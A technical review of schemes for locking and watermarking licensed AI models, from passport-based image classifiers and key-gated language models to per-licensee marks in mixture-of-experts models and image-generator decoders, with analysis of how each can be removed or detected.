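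The authority also needs to know the owner's public key beforehand. Otherwise, with the original formula, a licensee could take their own working passport, write a new copyright text and solve for a public key that makes the hash match. In the small example, a licensee with the message 2 and r = 7 can present the public key 12, because 2² · 12⁷ mod 23 is also 18. This false claim would pass all four tests, so the owner should register the public key with a third party before distributing the first copy.

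### How a licensee can remove the lock

CHIP's lock is useful against someone who obtains a copy without its passport. With 100 random passports, a protected AlexNet averaged 10.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. A thief with some training data might do better. Chen and colleagues' 2023 attack used a tenth of the data to rebuild working factors for older passport models, which is a much stronger test than trying random passports.

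The lock does little to stop a licensee from sharing the model. The simplest way is to pass on the copy with its passport, which lets the recipient use the model normally. The owner could still trace that copy, so the risk of discovery may deter some licensees.

A more careful licensee could remove both the lock and the trace. Xu and colleagues intend CHIP to protect copies from buyers who can read the architecture and weights. But γ and β depend only on the passport and the weights, not on the model's input, so both factors are constants for any given copy. The licensee can calculate them once, store them in an ordinary normalisation layer, and delete the passport and the two-layer networks. This takes no training and produces an equally accurate model that anyone can run.

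Tracing by passport would then fail, because the licensee has deleted the two-layer networks, the part of the copy that fitted only one passport. The remaining weights are the same in all copies, and the balance loss has made the factors nearly the same too, so the model should work if the owner puts back any licensee's networks and passport.

Small differences in the factors would remain, and an owner who had recorded each copy's exact values could compare them, but a little further training would probably blur the differences. The signature would still show whose model it was, because it depends on the shared weights. Xu and colleagues' removal experiments test whether this signature survives, not whether a licensee can remove the lock.

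### Hosted access

With hosted access, one master model serves everyone. The owner generates a random passport for each user and computes a matching certificate without any optimisation. The server accepts a request if the chameleon hash of the user's passport and certificate equals ξ. It then runs the passport-free branch, which is faster, so the passport doesn't affect the answer.

In Xu and colleagues' test, the server accepted all 100 genuine pairs and rejected 300 forgeries. The forgeries had a random passport, a random certificate or both, so a match was extremely unlikely. The test therefore confirms that the software works but provides little evidence about attackers who have learned the secret key, since they could create new pairs that satisfy the equation.

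The owner can issue or revoke a passport at any time. Since a revoked pair still gives the right hash, the server has to keep a list of revoked or valid passports. A list of valid passports would also reject pairs made with a stolen secret key, but it would do the same job as an ordinary list of access keys.

Most of CHIP's advantage over earlier passport schemes is therefore in distributed copies.

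| Scheme | Hosted access | Distributed copy | Whom a leaked copy identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (2019) | No separate user credentials | Needs one passport shared by all users, or none | Owner |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | No separate user credentials | Runs without a passport | Owner |
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | No separate user credentials | Runs without a passport | Owner |
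| Cui and colleagues (2024) | A passport for each user | Runs without a passport | Owner |
| Xu and colleagues (2025) | A passport for each user, which the owner can revoke | Needs its own passport | Owner, and the licensee if the passport layers are intact |

### Later locks for image models

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a method that gives every user the same locked model and a separate credential. KeyObf multiplies the weights of some layers by a number α and reverses the effect later by multiplying by 1/α. The owner splits this correction into two factors, leaving one in the model and putting the other in the credential. If α is 0.2, the correction is 5, which the owner might split into 0.25 in the model and 20 in the credential.

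The credential is a file that contains all the missing factors, encrypted with the user's key. To add a user, the owner encrypts the same factors with a new key and leaves the model unchanged. On six small image classifiers, accuracy for authorised users fell by an average of 0.01 percentage points. Average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds, but splitting the correction between model and credential accounted for only about one millisecond of the increase.

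Song and colleagues also searched for the missing factors by trial and error, using 100 labelled images and up to 2,000 attempts. The search succeeded in all three trials when the model had ten factors, but recovered only 1.9% accuracy on average when it had 352. Someone who has extracted the weights could instead use gradients, which show how to change each factor to reduce the error. That would be a harder test of the protection.

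Song and colleagues assume in their security model that authorised users do not share credentials. But every user can decrypt the same factors, so one user who publishes them unlocks the model for everyone. The owner could not tell from the factors who had published them. Song and colleagues leave revocation to future work.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Authority Backdoor*, tie a model to a device instead. They train it on correctly labelled images marked with a pattern derived from the device's hardware, and on unmarked images with wrong labels. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 94.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the pattern and 6.02% without it. An attacker who knew about the lock could reconstruct a working pattern by optimisation, so Yang and colleagues added noise during training and took a majority vote over noisy versions of each input. The attacker's accuracy then fell to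 9.25%. But training builds the lock for one device, so each device needs its own training run, which CHIP avoids.

Updates are another problem, because retraining a locked model can stop its key from working. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) addresses this with *AdaLoc*, a method in which the key is a small set of the model's most important weights. The owner makes all later changes in those weights, so the rest of the model stays locked after an update. The paper leaves language models to future work. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, finds locking much less developed than methods that prove ownership after a theft.

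### Keys for language models

A simple way to lock a language model is to require a password in the prompt. *Identity Lock* (2025) fine-tunes a model to answer only when the prompt contains secret "wake words" in the right places. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that someone with the weights can train such a model to answer without the password. In earlier work they cite, a few example answers were enough to recover the locked abilities.

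El Feghali and colleagues use a key that rearranges the model's weights. The key lists pairs of attention heads and neurons, the model's internal processing units, that have to swap places between layers. These units hold about 5% of the weights. Swapping them gives extra abilities to a model that otherwise works as an ordinary public version. The model has to be trained in both arrangements from the start, so an owner can't add this lock to a finished model. The extra computation can be as low as about 5%.

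A model with 180 million weights recalled all the facts in 400 invented biographies when given the key, and none without it. An attacker who trained the public version on half of the biographies learned nothing about the other half, and applying up to 90% of the key gave almost no access. The results are weaker evidence that skills can be locked, since an attacker can, for instance, teach the model Spanish by training it on public Spanish text. El Feghali and colleagues tested no model larger than 650 million weights and offer no cryptographic proof of security.

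Their scheme gives everyone at the same level of access the same key. For a model with 100 billion weights, they estimate that the key would be about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email. If it leaked, anyone with the public weights could use the locked abilities, and nobody could tell from the key which user had leaked it.

Other methods use separate keys within one model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) gives each organisation its own key and adapter, and the owner can replace or cancel a key without retraining the base model. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles the model's internal values and returns a dummy reply if the key is wrong. Cancelling a key works only if the owner controls the running model, because a licensee who has a copy can keep using the old version.

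CHIP pairs a different copy of a small image classifier with each licensee's key, but none of these language-model methods does the same for language models. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* gives each licensee a different copy of a language model, but each copy carries only a watermark and runs without a key.

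## Marking each copy of a model by combining parts trained once

A licensee mark helps only after a leak, but it is much easier to apply to a large model than a lock is. Researchers have marked language models with up to 70 billion weights in under two minutes, but have tested CHIP only on small networks.

To avoid training the model separately for each licensee, the owner prepares a set of changes that don't break the model. The owner then uses each licensee's codeword to choose which changes go into that licensee's copy.

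### Reordering the weights

The changes that take the least computing need no training, because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which multiply their input by 2 and by 3. The next layer multiplies the first result by 10 and the second by 1, and adds them. An input of 1 gives 10·2 + 1·3 = 23. If the owner swaps the two neurons and also swaps the weights 10 and 1, the file changes but the model behaves as before, since 1·3 + 10·2 is also 23.

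*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses this freedom to hide a licensee's identity. For each block of the model, the owner draws 256 random orderings of its neurons and numbers the orderings from 0 to 255. The identity is a string of bytes, and each byte selects the ordering for one block. At two bytes per layer, a 32-layer model carries 64 bytes. The owner can also rescale weights by multiplying those in one layer by some factor and dividing the matching weights in the next layer by the same factor.

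To read the mark, the owner applies all 256 orderings to the original weights of a block and sees which result is closest to the suspect copy. This is a white-box check, and it has to be, since marked copies give the same answers as the original. (Not quite the same, in fact. Rounding changed about 0.2% of the predicted words when Fernandez and colleagues only reordered the weights, and 1.8% when they combined all their transformations.)

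Reordering a model with 7 billion weights took 3.5 seconds on ordinary processors, and one with 70 billion took 37 seconds. Every byte of the mark was still readable after fine-tuning, or after half the weights were deleted. The owner needs far fewer than all 64 bytes, since 8 correct ones would occur by chance only about once in 100 million times.

The method's weakness is that a licensee can reorder the neurons as easily as the owner can. The owner could still match the neurons with the originals, but would find only the licensee's new order, which does not identify the licensee. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the owner would then know the model is an unauthorised copy but not who leaked it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) treats reordering as a particularly important attack on any method that identifies models by their weights, because it needs no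 retraining and leaves the model working.

### A mark that survives reordering

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, tie the mark to quantities that reordering and rescaling leave unchanged. They calculate these quantities from the parts of the model that decide how much attention one word pays to another. Then they alter a few numbers in the embedding table, which turns each word into a list of numbers, so that

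A · Mᵀ = 0

Here A contains the unchanging quantities, and M contains rows of the embedding table, each rearranged by one licensee's secret key.

In a small example, A is (2, 1, 3) and the key arranges a row as (4, x, −1). The owner solves 2·4 + x − 3 = 0 and stores x = −5. Someone who tries another key might arrange the same row as (−5, 4, −1) and get −9 instead of zero. A real copy has 50 marked rows, and solving the equations requires no training.

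To check a suspect model, the owner needs its weights and those of the original model. The owner first restores the original order of the embedding table, then compares each licensee's key with random keys. In one setting, a row counts if the licensee's key gives a result among the 20% closest to zero, and a match requires 30 of the 50 rows to count. With a wrong key, about 10 rows would count. If the rows are independent, the chance of wrongly accusing any of 100,000 licensees is 0.007%.

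Guo and colleagues detected the mark in every test on three unmodified language models. After modification, detection was weakest on the smallest model, Gemma-2B, and fell to 84% when they compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They also lowered the threshold for a match to 28 rows to allow for fine-tuning, which raises the chance of a wrong match to 0.2%.

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) rates the scheme as not robust against attacks, but this is weak evidence because the scheme is not among the eleven methods the paper compares experimentally. A more serious limitation, which the paper also notes, is that the scheme works only with access to the weights. If a pirate puts a leaked copy behind a paid online service, neither this method nor simple reordering can show where the copy came from.

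### One branch for each bit

Hot-Swap MarkBoard, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2025, makes the mark readable from the model's answers. The owner attaches several adapter branches to the model, one for each bit, and a small router that decides how much each branch contributes:

W = W₀ + Σ ωᵢ · BᵢA

W₀ is the original weights, Bᵢ belongs to branch i, all branches share A, and the router's scores ωᵢ add up to 1. The router mixes the branches to suit the task for ordinary inputs. When an input contains trigger i, the router gives branch i a score of 1 and the others 0, so only branch i determines the reaction.

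The owner trains two versions of every branch, and only one of them reacts to the trigger. A licensee with the signature 101 gets the reacting version of branches 1 and 3 and the plain version of branch 2. Making a new copy of the model takes milliseconds because the owner only has to duplicate a few small tables.

Swapping works only if the two versions of a branch behave alike on ordinary inputs, so Zhang and colleagues penalise differences between them during training. Without this penalty, the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 78.28% to 68.62%. The router also needs its own training, because without it, removing one bit's mark made all the other bits unreadable.

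Zhang and colleagues made 1,000 marked copies of each model they tested, including image classifiers, an image generator and two language models. They identified every copy correctly, and the classifiers lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. More than 99% of the bits in the marks survived when they fine-tuned copies on 30% of the original training data for up to 100 passes.

Although 28 branches allow 2²⁸, or about 268 million, signatures, an owner should not issue that many copies. If every signature belonged to someone, one misread bit would make a copy's signature match an innocent licensee's. With 10,000 licensees, the owner can choose signatures that all differ from one another by several bits and still identify the right copy after an error or two.

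The branches are separate from the rest of the model, so a licensee could delete them. To prevent this, the owner adds a different random matrix to each copy's original weights and subtracts it from the branches, so that the two cancel out in normal use. When Zhang and colleagues removed the branches, the random matrix remained and the classifier's accuracy fell to 1%, no better than guessing among 100 categories. Swapping even one branch between two copies also badly damaged the copies.

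A licensee might get round this defence by replacing the router instead of the branches. If the owner has subtracted the matrix from every branch, the matrix cancels out whenever the scores add up to 1, so the new router could score all branches equally. In a ten-bit copy, each trigger would then get only a tenth of its branch's effect, which might be too little to produce the telltale answer.

### Using the choice of expert as a mark

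*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, by Liu, Shin and Wang, presents a method called PPMoE, in which the owner merges the adapters into the model's ordinary weights. A marked copy therefore has no separate part to remove, and it has the same structure, size and speed as the original.

PPMoE works only on mixture-of-experts models, which now include many of the largest language models. Some layers of such a model consist of many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses only the few with the highest scores. OLMoE, the smallest model in the tests, has 64 experts in each of these layers and uses 8 for each token. The scores depend on the output of the attention layers before the router.

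PPMoE changes only the attention layers. With an ordinary prompt, the router should choose almost the same experts as before. But if the prompt starts with a secret trigger, the changed attention layers push a specific expert into the router's top eight, and the owner can identify one symbol of the codeword by checking which expert it is. For instance, the owner might assign experts 12, 27, 40 and 51 in layer 5 to the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the trigger puts expert 51 in the top eight, the symbol is 3.

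The owner avoids experts that the router uses often, because the router would pick them even without a trigger and cause false readings. The marked layers are in the middle of the model because earlier layers don't yet respond enough to a trigger at the start of the prompt, and changing the last layers would harm the answers more.

### Four billion codewords from 64 adapters

In the standard setting, a codeword has 16 positions, and each position has one of four symbols. The owner trains one adapter for each combination of position and symbol, or 16 · 4 = 64 adapters. These are enough for 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) codewords.

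Each copy contains 16 of the adapters. For a codeword that begins 3, 1, 0, the owner takes the adapter for symbol 3 in position 1, the one for symbol 1 in position 2, the one for symbol 0 in position 3, and so on. The owner then adds them to the attention weights W:

W_u = W + (α/r) · Σ BᵢAᵢ, summed over the 16 chosen adapters

BᵢAᵢ is the product of an adapter's two thin tables, and α/r is a fixed factor, which is 2 in the experiments. Suppose a weight is 0.500 and, for simplicity, a codeword has only two positions. If one licensee's adapters contribute 0.003 and −0.001, their sum is doubled to 0.004, and the weight in that copy becomes 0.504. Another licensee with a different first symbol might get −0.002 and −0.001, so the weight becomes 0.494.

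Four symbols per position are more convenient than the two used in Hot-Swap MarkBoard. Sixteen positions with four symbols each give the same number of codewords as 32 positions with two, and both designs need 64 adapters. But with two symbols, each copy would contain 32 adapters and take 32 triggers to check, instead of 16 of each.

The number of experts limits the length of the codeword, since no two positions in the same layer can share an expert. OLMoE has four marked layers with 48 eligible experts in each. With four experts per position, each layer has room for 12 positions, and the whole model has room for 48 positions.

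On a single graphics processor, training all 64 adapters took 1.3 hours for OLMoE and 2.1 hours for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 15.7 billion weights. Making a copy on a desktop computer then took 0.6 seconds for OLMoE and 3.2 seconds for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The owner picks the codewords at random from a Tardos code, which is designed to trace licensees who combine their copies.

### Training the adapters to work together

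The main training penalty for an adapter compares the score of its designated expert with the highest score of any other expert:

penalty = max(10 + highest other score − designated expert's score, 0)

If the designated expert scores 4 and the best of the others scores 6, the penalty is 12. It reaches zero only when the designated expert is 10 points ahead. A large lead reduces quality somewhat but makes the mark durable. When Liu, Shin and Wang trained OLMoE with a lead of 2 points, the copies stayed slightly closer to the original than with a lead of 10, but after crude compression only 20.3% of the symbols were readable, compared with 93.8%.

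Three further penalties limit the adapters' unwanted effects. One keeps the copy's routing and answers on ordinary prompts close to the original's. Another keeps the experts for the other three symbols out of the top eight. Without it, a second symbol appeared at 510 of the 800 positions in 50 test copies. The third penalises an adapter that reacts to another position's trigger or reacts when there is no trigger. Leaving it out produced 147 false readings on ordinary prompts.

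Even so, adapters that work well one at a time can fail when the owner combines them, because each may still shift the scores a little in response to another position's trigger. If 15 adapters each lower the designated expert's score by 0.7, together they lower it by 10.5, which eliminates its lead.

So in every second training step, PPMoE combines the adapter with 15 others chosen at random and trains all 16 together. These steps raised the number of codewords the owner could recover in full from 25 of 50 to all 50. Because the combinations are random, the adapters learn to work in any codeword, including those of licensees who sign up years later.

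### Reading the codeword from a suspect's weights

An owner who has the suspect model's weights can read the codeword in two ways. The more direct way is to run the model on prompts with each trigger and watch the router. For each symbol, the owner counts how often its expert makes the selection in the suspect model and in the original, and calculates

Z = (count in suspect − count in original) / (σ · √M)

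where M is the number of prompts and σ is the spread to expect if the router picked experts at random. The owner accepts a symbol if Z is at least 5. For OLMoE, σ is about 0.33. With 24 prompts, an expert that appears every time in the suspect and never in the original gets a Z of 14.8, and a lead of nine prompts is enough to pass.

The owner can also check a suspect copy's weights for the adapters directly. Subtracting the original model's weights leaves roughly the sum of the adapters in that copy, and a least-squares fit estimates how much of each of the 64 adapters is present. In unmodified copies, the estimates were above 0.9998 for adapters that were present and about 0.0001 for those that were not.

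This second reading also works against the attack that defeats Fernandez and colleagues' marks. If a licensee has reordered or rescaled the weights, the owner first matches them with the original and reverses the change. After such changes, the estimates were still at least 0.996 for the right adapters and at most 0.001 for the wrong ones. PPMoE's mark can still be read because it is in the weights' values, whereas reordering destroys a mark that consists only of an order.

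Both readings recovered every symbol in 50 copies of each of five models, the largest with 30.5 billion weights. They also identified every copy correctly in tests with up to 10,000 licensees.

### Reading it from the answers

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the owner can send it prompts that contain a trigger and collect its answers. The owner then works out which candidate copy, made from the same adapters, would be most likely to produce those answers.

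Trying all 4.3 billion candidates is impossible, so the search starts with the symbol that fits best at each position on its own. It then goes through the positions one by one, trying all four symbols at each while keeping the other positions fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round tests only 64 candidates. Finally, the owner checks that the winning copy explains the answers better than the unmarked original does, because the search would find a best codeword even for a model with no mark.

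Liu, Shin and Wang recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full using 128 queries per copy and only the text of the answers, up to 32 tokens each. They recovered 239 using 256 queries per copy to a service that also reveals next-token probabilities. The test gave no false alarms on the five unmarked originals.

These results are good, but the tests were easier than a real investigation. The suspect model always gave its most likely answer, whereas commercial services usually add some randomness. A service may also put its own hidden instructions before the user's prompt. PPMoE recovered all the codewords under five unfamiliar sets of instructions, but only from the routing, and with the original model running under the same instructions, which an outside investigator would not know. A real search would also come across unrelated models from other companies, which are a harder test for false alarms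 than the five original models.

### What the mark survives

Removing rarely used experts is the most effective attack in the paper. It makes the model smaller with little loss of quality, so a licensee might do it even without knowing about the mark. PPMoE is vulnerable because it relies on rarely used experts to avoid false readings, and those are removed first. The table gives the share of symbols that the owner could still read.

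| Change to the copy | From the routing | From the weights | From the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | At least 98.8% |
| Least-used 25% of experts removed | 68.8–76.6% | 100% | At least 71.1% |
| Least-used 50% of experts removed | 32.8–59.4% | 100% | At least 71.1% |
| Attention weights compressed to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a quarter of the experts removed, the owner could still identify at least 90.1% of copies among 10,000 licensees from the routing alone. The licensees' codewords are thinly spread among 4.3 billion possibilities, so a partly damaged codeword usually still has a single closest match. With half of the experts removed, the rate fell to between 12.3% and 72.9%, depending on the model. The owner can avoid this problem by reading the weights, because the adapters are in the attention layers, which this attack does not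 change.

Fine-tuning left at least 98% of the symbols readable from the routing and all of them readable from the answers. But the fine-tuning was very light, at 300 steps of two examples each, or 600 examples in total. A company adapting a model to its business may use many thousands. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning test was much tougher.

Liu, Shin and Wang also tested an attacker who understands the method but doesn't know the triggers. This attacker guesses triggers and trains the router to avoid the designated experts when those guesses appear in the input. The training had no effect on the real triggers. Their threat model leaves out attackers who have the resources to train a new model on many of the marked copy's answers.

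### What it costs in accuracy

PPMoE lowers accuracy more than Hot-Swap MarkBoard does, at least for some models. The table compares each original model with the average of three marked copies on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (MBPP), factual questions (PopQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD).

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | PopQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 67.6 → 65.0 | 25.8 → 27.4 | 18.4 → 17.6 | 52.6 → 51.7 |
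| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 39.3 → 38.9 | 29.4 → 27.7 | 19.2 → 19.8 | 45.7 → 38.3 |
| Moonlight | 67.4 → 62.7 | 55.8 → 49.9 | 19.3 → 20.0 | 42.4 → 38.2 |
| Qwen3 | 86.6 → 85.1 | 76.2 → 73.7 | 27.6 → 27.3 | 63.8 → 67.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 92.7 → 90.6 | 77.4 → 74.1 | 24.3 → 23.8 | 77.1 → 78.2 |

On average, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the original accuracy. Liu, Shin and Wang call the loss negligible, which is fair for factual questions, but all five models got worse at mathematics and four got worse at programming. Moonlight lost 4.7 points on GSM8K and 5.9 on MBPP, and a customer who pays for a coding assistant would probably notice that. An owner would be wise to test several marked copies on the licensee's kind of work before selling any.

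Other marks for mixture-of-experts models can distort a model more than PPMoE does. PathMark, which needs a separate training run for each mark, also recovered every symbol. But it changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by an average of 12.2%, compared with 2.3% for PPMoE.

### A version for jointly trained models

A model can leak before it is finished. In federated learning, several organisations train a model together through a server, without sharing their data. The server sends out the current model, each organisation improves it on its own data, and the server combines the improvements and sends out the result. Every participant therefore has a working copy throughout training.

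*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks these copies with a single trained part. The server trains the embedding of one trigger word, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, until the word makes the model give a particular answer. It then uses the same list as the embedding of a different word in each participant's copy. If a leaked model gives that answer to only one participant's word, the server can trace the model to that participant.

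With ten participants, the right word produced the expected answer at least 95% of the time on all eleven datasets, and accuracy usually stayed within one or two points of the unmarked model's. The method suits small groups better than a large customer base, because each participant needs a separate trigger and the server may have to try them all. PPMoE can tell billions of copies apart with 16 triggers.

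Zhao and colleagues assume that participants don't know about the marks and don't work together. The method depends heavily on these assumptions. Participants' training doesn't change the embedding table, so if the group started from a public model, a suspicious participant could compare their table with the public model's, find the one row that differs and restore it.

### What the owner has to keep secret

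| Method | What has to stay secret | What the owner needs from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | The use of the method itself | Weights |
| Guo and colleagues | The original weights and the licensees' keys | Weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | The triggers and the original weights | Answers |
| Liu, Shin and Wang | The triggers, the original weights and the list of codewords | Weights or answers |
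| Zhao and colleagues | The existence of the marks and the trigger words | Answers |

A marking method that relies on secrecy is a poor choice for commercial licensing, because thousands of customers may read the paper that describes it. Dai and colleagues' method, SEAL, hides an ownership mark in a model's internal representation of facts it has already learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They treat the procedure as public, while the owner keeps secret the choice of facts, the vectors that encode the bits, and the tokens and reference data for the black-box check.

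The original weights must stay secret, so this approach doesn't work for a model its owner has already released. A pirate can download the unmarked version and has no reason to use a licensee's copy. The five models in PPMoE's tests are all public, so they only stand in for a private one.

Triggers are harder to protect than weights because the owner has to use them. In PPMoE, all licensees' copies have the same 16 triggers. To check an online service from its text answers, the owner sends each trigger eight times, as a strange string of characters at the start of a prompt. An operator who reads the logs could spot the strings and block them, or publish them so that other pirates can block them too. The owner might then need a suspect's weights to trace the copy. An owner should therefore query a suspicious service sparingly and save the answers from the first attempt.

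## Marking every image that a licensed copy produces

An owner investigating misuse may have only an image to test. If someone posts a faked photograph of a politician, the owner has neither the weights of the copy that made it nor an online service to query. To trace the image, the owner must have built each licensee's copy so that every image it generates carries that licensee's mark.

Image generators leave slight statistical traces in their output. These can reveal which model made an unmarked image, but not which copy, because identical copies leave the same traces. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a small neural network that recognises the traces in patches of 64 by 64 pixels. It was 98.9% accurate on one benchmark.

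### Why the mark belongs in the weights

The simplest method is to add an invisible mark after generating the image. The public release of Stable Diffusion did this, but users could turn the marking off by disabling one line of code, as Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature*. As with text, the mark in a distributed copy therefore has to come from the weights. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) takes this approach for models that the owner releases openly.

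A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *SERUM* (2026) hides the mark in the starting noise by giving each user a different combination of noise patterns. With three patterns per user, a hundred patterns would be enough for 161,700 users. The method could suit a hosted service, but a licensee with a copy of the model could avoid the mark by starting from ordinary noise.

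Most methods for distributed copies change the decoder instead. Models such as Stable Diffusion remove noise from a compressed version of the image, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels. Every image passes through the decoder, which the owner can adjust without retraining the rest of the model.

### From one training run per copy to one for all

Kim, Ren and Yang (2020), in *Decentralized Attribution of Generative Models*, gave each user's copy of the model its own key. The key φ is a pattern the size of an image, and the copy adds a multiple of it to every image it generates. To test an image x, the owner multiplies each pixel value by the matching value in the pattern and adds the products to get φᵀx. A positive total means the image came from that copy. The owner chooses keys that are perpendicular to one another and that give a negative total for ordinary images.

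Suppose an image consists of two values, (−1, −2), and a licensee's key is (1, 0). The licensee's copy adds four times the key to the image, which gives (3, −2), and the test for that key returns 3. For another licensee's key, (0, 1), the test returns −2 and does not flag that licensee. But for a key at 45 degrees to the correct one, such as (0.7, 0.7), it returns 0.7 and wrongly flags an innocent licensee. In the experiments, the test traced 93% to 99% of images to the right copy when the keys were perpendicular, compared with 13% to 18% when they were 45 degrees apart.

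Each copy needed its own training run, because a licensee could remove a pattern that the software added afterwards. Image quality also fell. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure, compares a set of generated images with real ones and is lower for better models. For portraits it rose from 12.4 to 35.2, and light shading appeared around eyes and lips.

In *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) made all the marked copies from only one training run. They used generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. A second network turned a 128-bit mark into scale factors for the generator's filters, so the owner could make a new copy by choosing new bits and computing the factors. The owner could read more than 99% of the bits from the images, and the FID for faces rose only from 9.4 to 11.5.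 But the owner had to train the generator from scratch with the marks in place.

*Attributing Image Generative Models using Latent Fingerprints* (Nie, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to mark images without extra training. To add a mark, the method slightly shifts the generator's internal description of each image, along directions that hardly change its appearance. The researchers recovered all 64 bits of the mark from at least 98.3% of images. Reading a mark is slow, because the owner has to search for the description and mark that best reproduce the image. Licensees also all receive the same network for drawing images, so one of them could probably skip the step that adds the shift.

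Two other methods from 2023 adjust the decoder of a finished model. With Stable Signature, the owner fine-tunes the decoder for each licensee, which takes about a minute. *WOUAF* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2023) cuts this to less than a second. By the paper's measurements, the 2020 method with a key for each user would take 8.4 hours per copy of Stable Diffusion. WOUAF adapts Yu and colleagues' idea by multiplying the decoder's weights by factors computed from a 32-bit mark. When a user asks to download the model, the distributor draws a new mark, computes that user's copy and records the mark in a database.

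WOUAF left image quality almost unchanged, with an FID of 24.42 compared with 24.48 for the original model. It changes only the decoder because, when the researchers also adjusted the network that removes the noise, the FID rose to 63.48 and only 89% of the bits were correct.

These accuracy figures count bits, and a mark can be wrong even if nearly all of its bits are right. Murthy L and Tripathi (2025), in *PALADIN*, found that WOUAF got 99.74% of bits right but made at least one error in 7% of marks. They used an error-correcting code, which lengthens the mark to 63 bits so that the owner can repair up to four errors. The code and a better network for reading the mark together reduced the share of wrong marks to 0.04%. The code can also report that a mark is too damaged to read, which is much better than naming the wrong user.

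### A small module in the decoder

The 2026 method of Fei and colleagues puts the mark in a small module just before the decoder's last layer. The module receives 128 channels, which are grids of numbers that describe the image, and computes

output = Conv₂(γ · Conv₁(input) + β)

Conv₁ and Conv₂ are small convolutions, while γ and β contain one scale factor and one shift for each channel. Two small networks, E_γ and E_β, compute these factors from the licensee's 48-bit mark m:

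γ = E_γ(m)

β = E_β(m)

Suppose a channel has the value 2 after Conv₁. A licensee with γ = 1.1 and β = 0 gets 2.2, and a licensee with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1 gets 1.9. Such differences across all the channels leave a faint pattern in the finished image, and another network, the extractor, reads the 48 bits from it.

The owner trains the decoder, the two small networks and the extractor together. Each training step compresses a real photograph and rebuilds it with a decoder that carries 48 random bits. The bits change at every step, so the networks learn to handle marks that the owner has not yet issued. In 70% of cases, the training program crops, blurs, compresses or otherwise edits the rebuilt image before passing it to the extractor.

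Training minimises the total

L = L_i + λ_m · L_m + λ_reg · L_reg

The image loss L_i measures how much the rebuilt photograph differs from the original, both pixel by pixel and in features that people notice. The mark loss L_m measures how badly the extractor reads the bits:

L_m = −Σ [mⱼ · log pⱼ + (1 − mⱼ) · log(1 − pⱼ)], summed over the 48 bits

Here pⱼ is the probability that the extractor gives to bit j being 1. If the bit is 1, a pⱼ of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a pⱼ of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

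The regularisation loss L_reg prepares the mark for later changes to the decoder's weights θ. In principle, the training program looks for the small change δ* that would damage the mark most, and computes the mark loss after that change. An exact search would take too long, so it takes a single step in the direction in which the mark loss rises fastest:

δ* = η · ∇L_m(θ)

L_reg = L_m(θ + δ*)

The gradient ∇L_m gives that direction, and η = 0.05 sets the step size. A licensee who fine-tunes the decoder for some other purpose makes many small changes without trying to damage the mark. If the mark can withstand the worst small change, it has a good chance of withstanding these changes too.

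To make a copy for a new licensee, the owner chooses 48 bits, runs the two small networks once and stores the resulting factors in the module. The owner also scrambles the module's parameters differently for each licensee. This doesn't affect a copy's output, but if licensees average their copies, the combined copy produces ruined images. Licensees receive only the finished decoder, and the owner keeps the extractor and the two small networks.

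The module adds at most 62 milliseconds to the roughly 4.7 seconds it takes to generate an image. The same marked decoder worked in three models, one that generates images from text and two that edit images, because all three share Stable Diffusion's decoder.

### Checking a named licensee or searching all of them

Fei and colleagues tested the mark against a single suspected licensee and in a search through all licensees. In both tests, a match required at least 41 of the 48 bits to agree. The single-suspect test used 32 marks and 1,000 images for each, and this rule accepted every genuine match and no false ones in about a million comparisons.

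Several licensees' marks may match an image well enough to pass, so the owner attributes the image to the licensee whose mark is closest. A search can correctly find that one of the owner's copies made the image and still name the wrong licensee, so Fei and colleagues also measured how often it named the right one. With 10,000 licensees and ten images from each, that rate stayed close to 100%.

The evidence on false alarms in a search is weaker because it comes from only 1,000 unmarked images. A test that small could easily miss an error rate of one in several thousand, which would matter to an owner who scans a whole social media platform. Fernandez and colleagues raised the threshold for Stable Signature from 41 to 44 of 48 bits when the number of users rose from one to 1,000, but Fei and colleagues kept it at 41 even for 10,000 users.

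Kim, Min and colleagues compared 5,000 images from other sources with a database of a million marks. They required 30 of 32 bits to agree and found no matches. This result is suspiciously good, because random bits would have produced a match for roughly one image in nine.

The bits the extractor reads from unmarked images are therefore probably not random. Fernandez and colleagues had this problem with their own extractor and corrected it. Without a correction, false matches may fall mostly on the few licensees whose marks resemble what the extractor usually reads from ordinary photographs.

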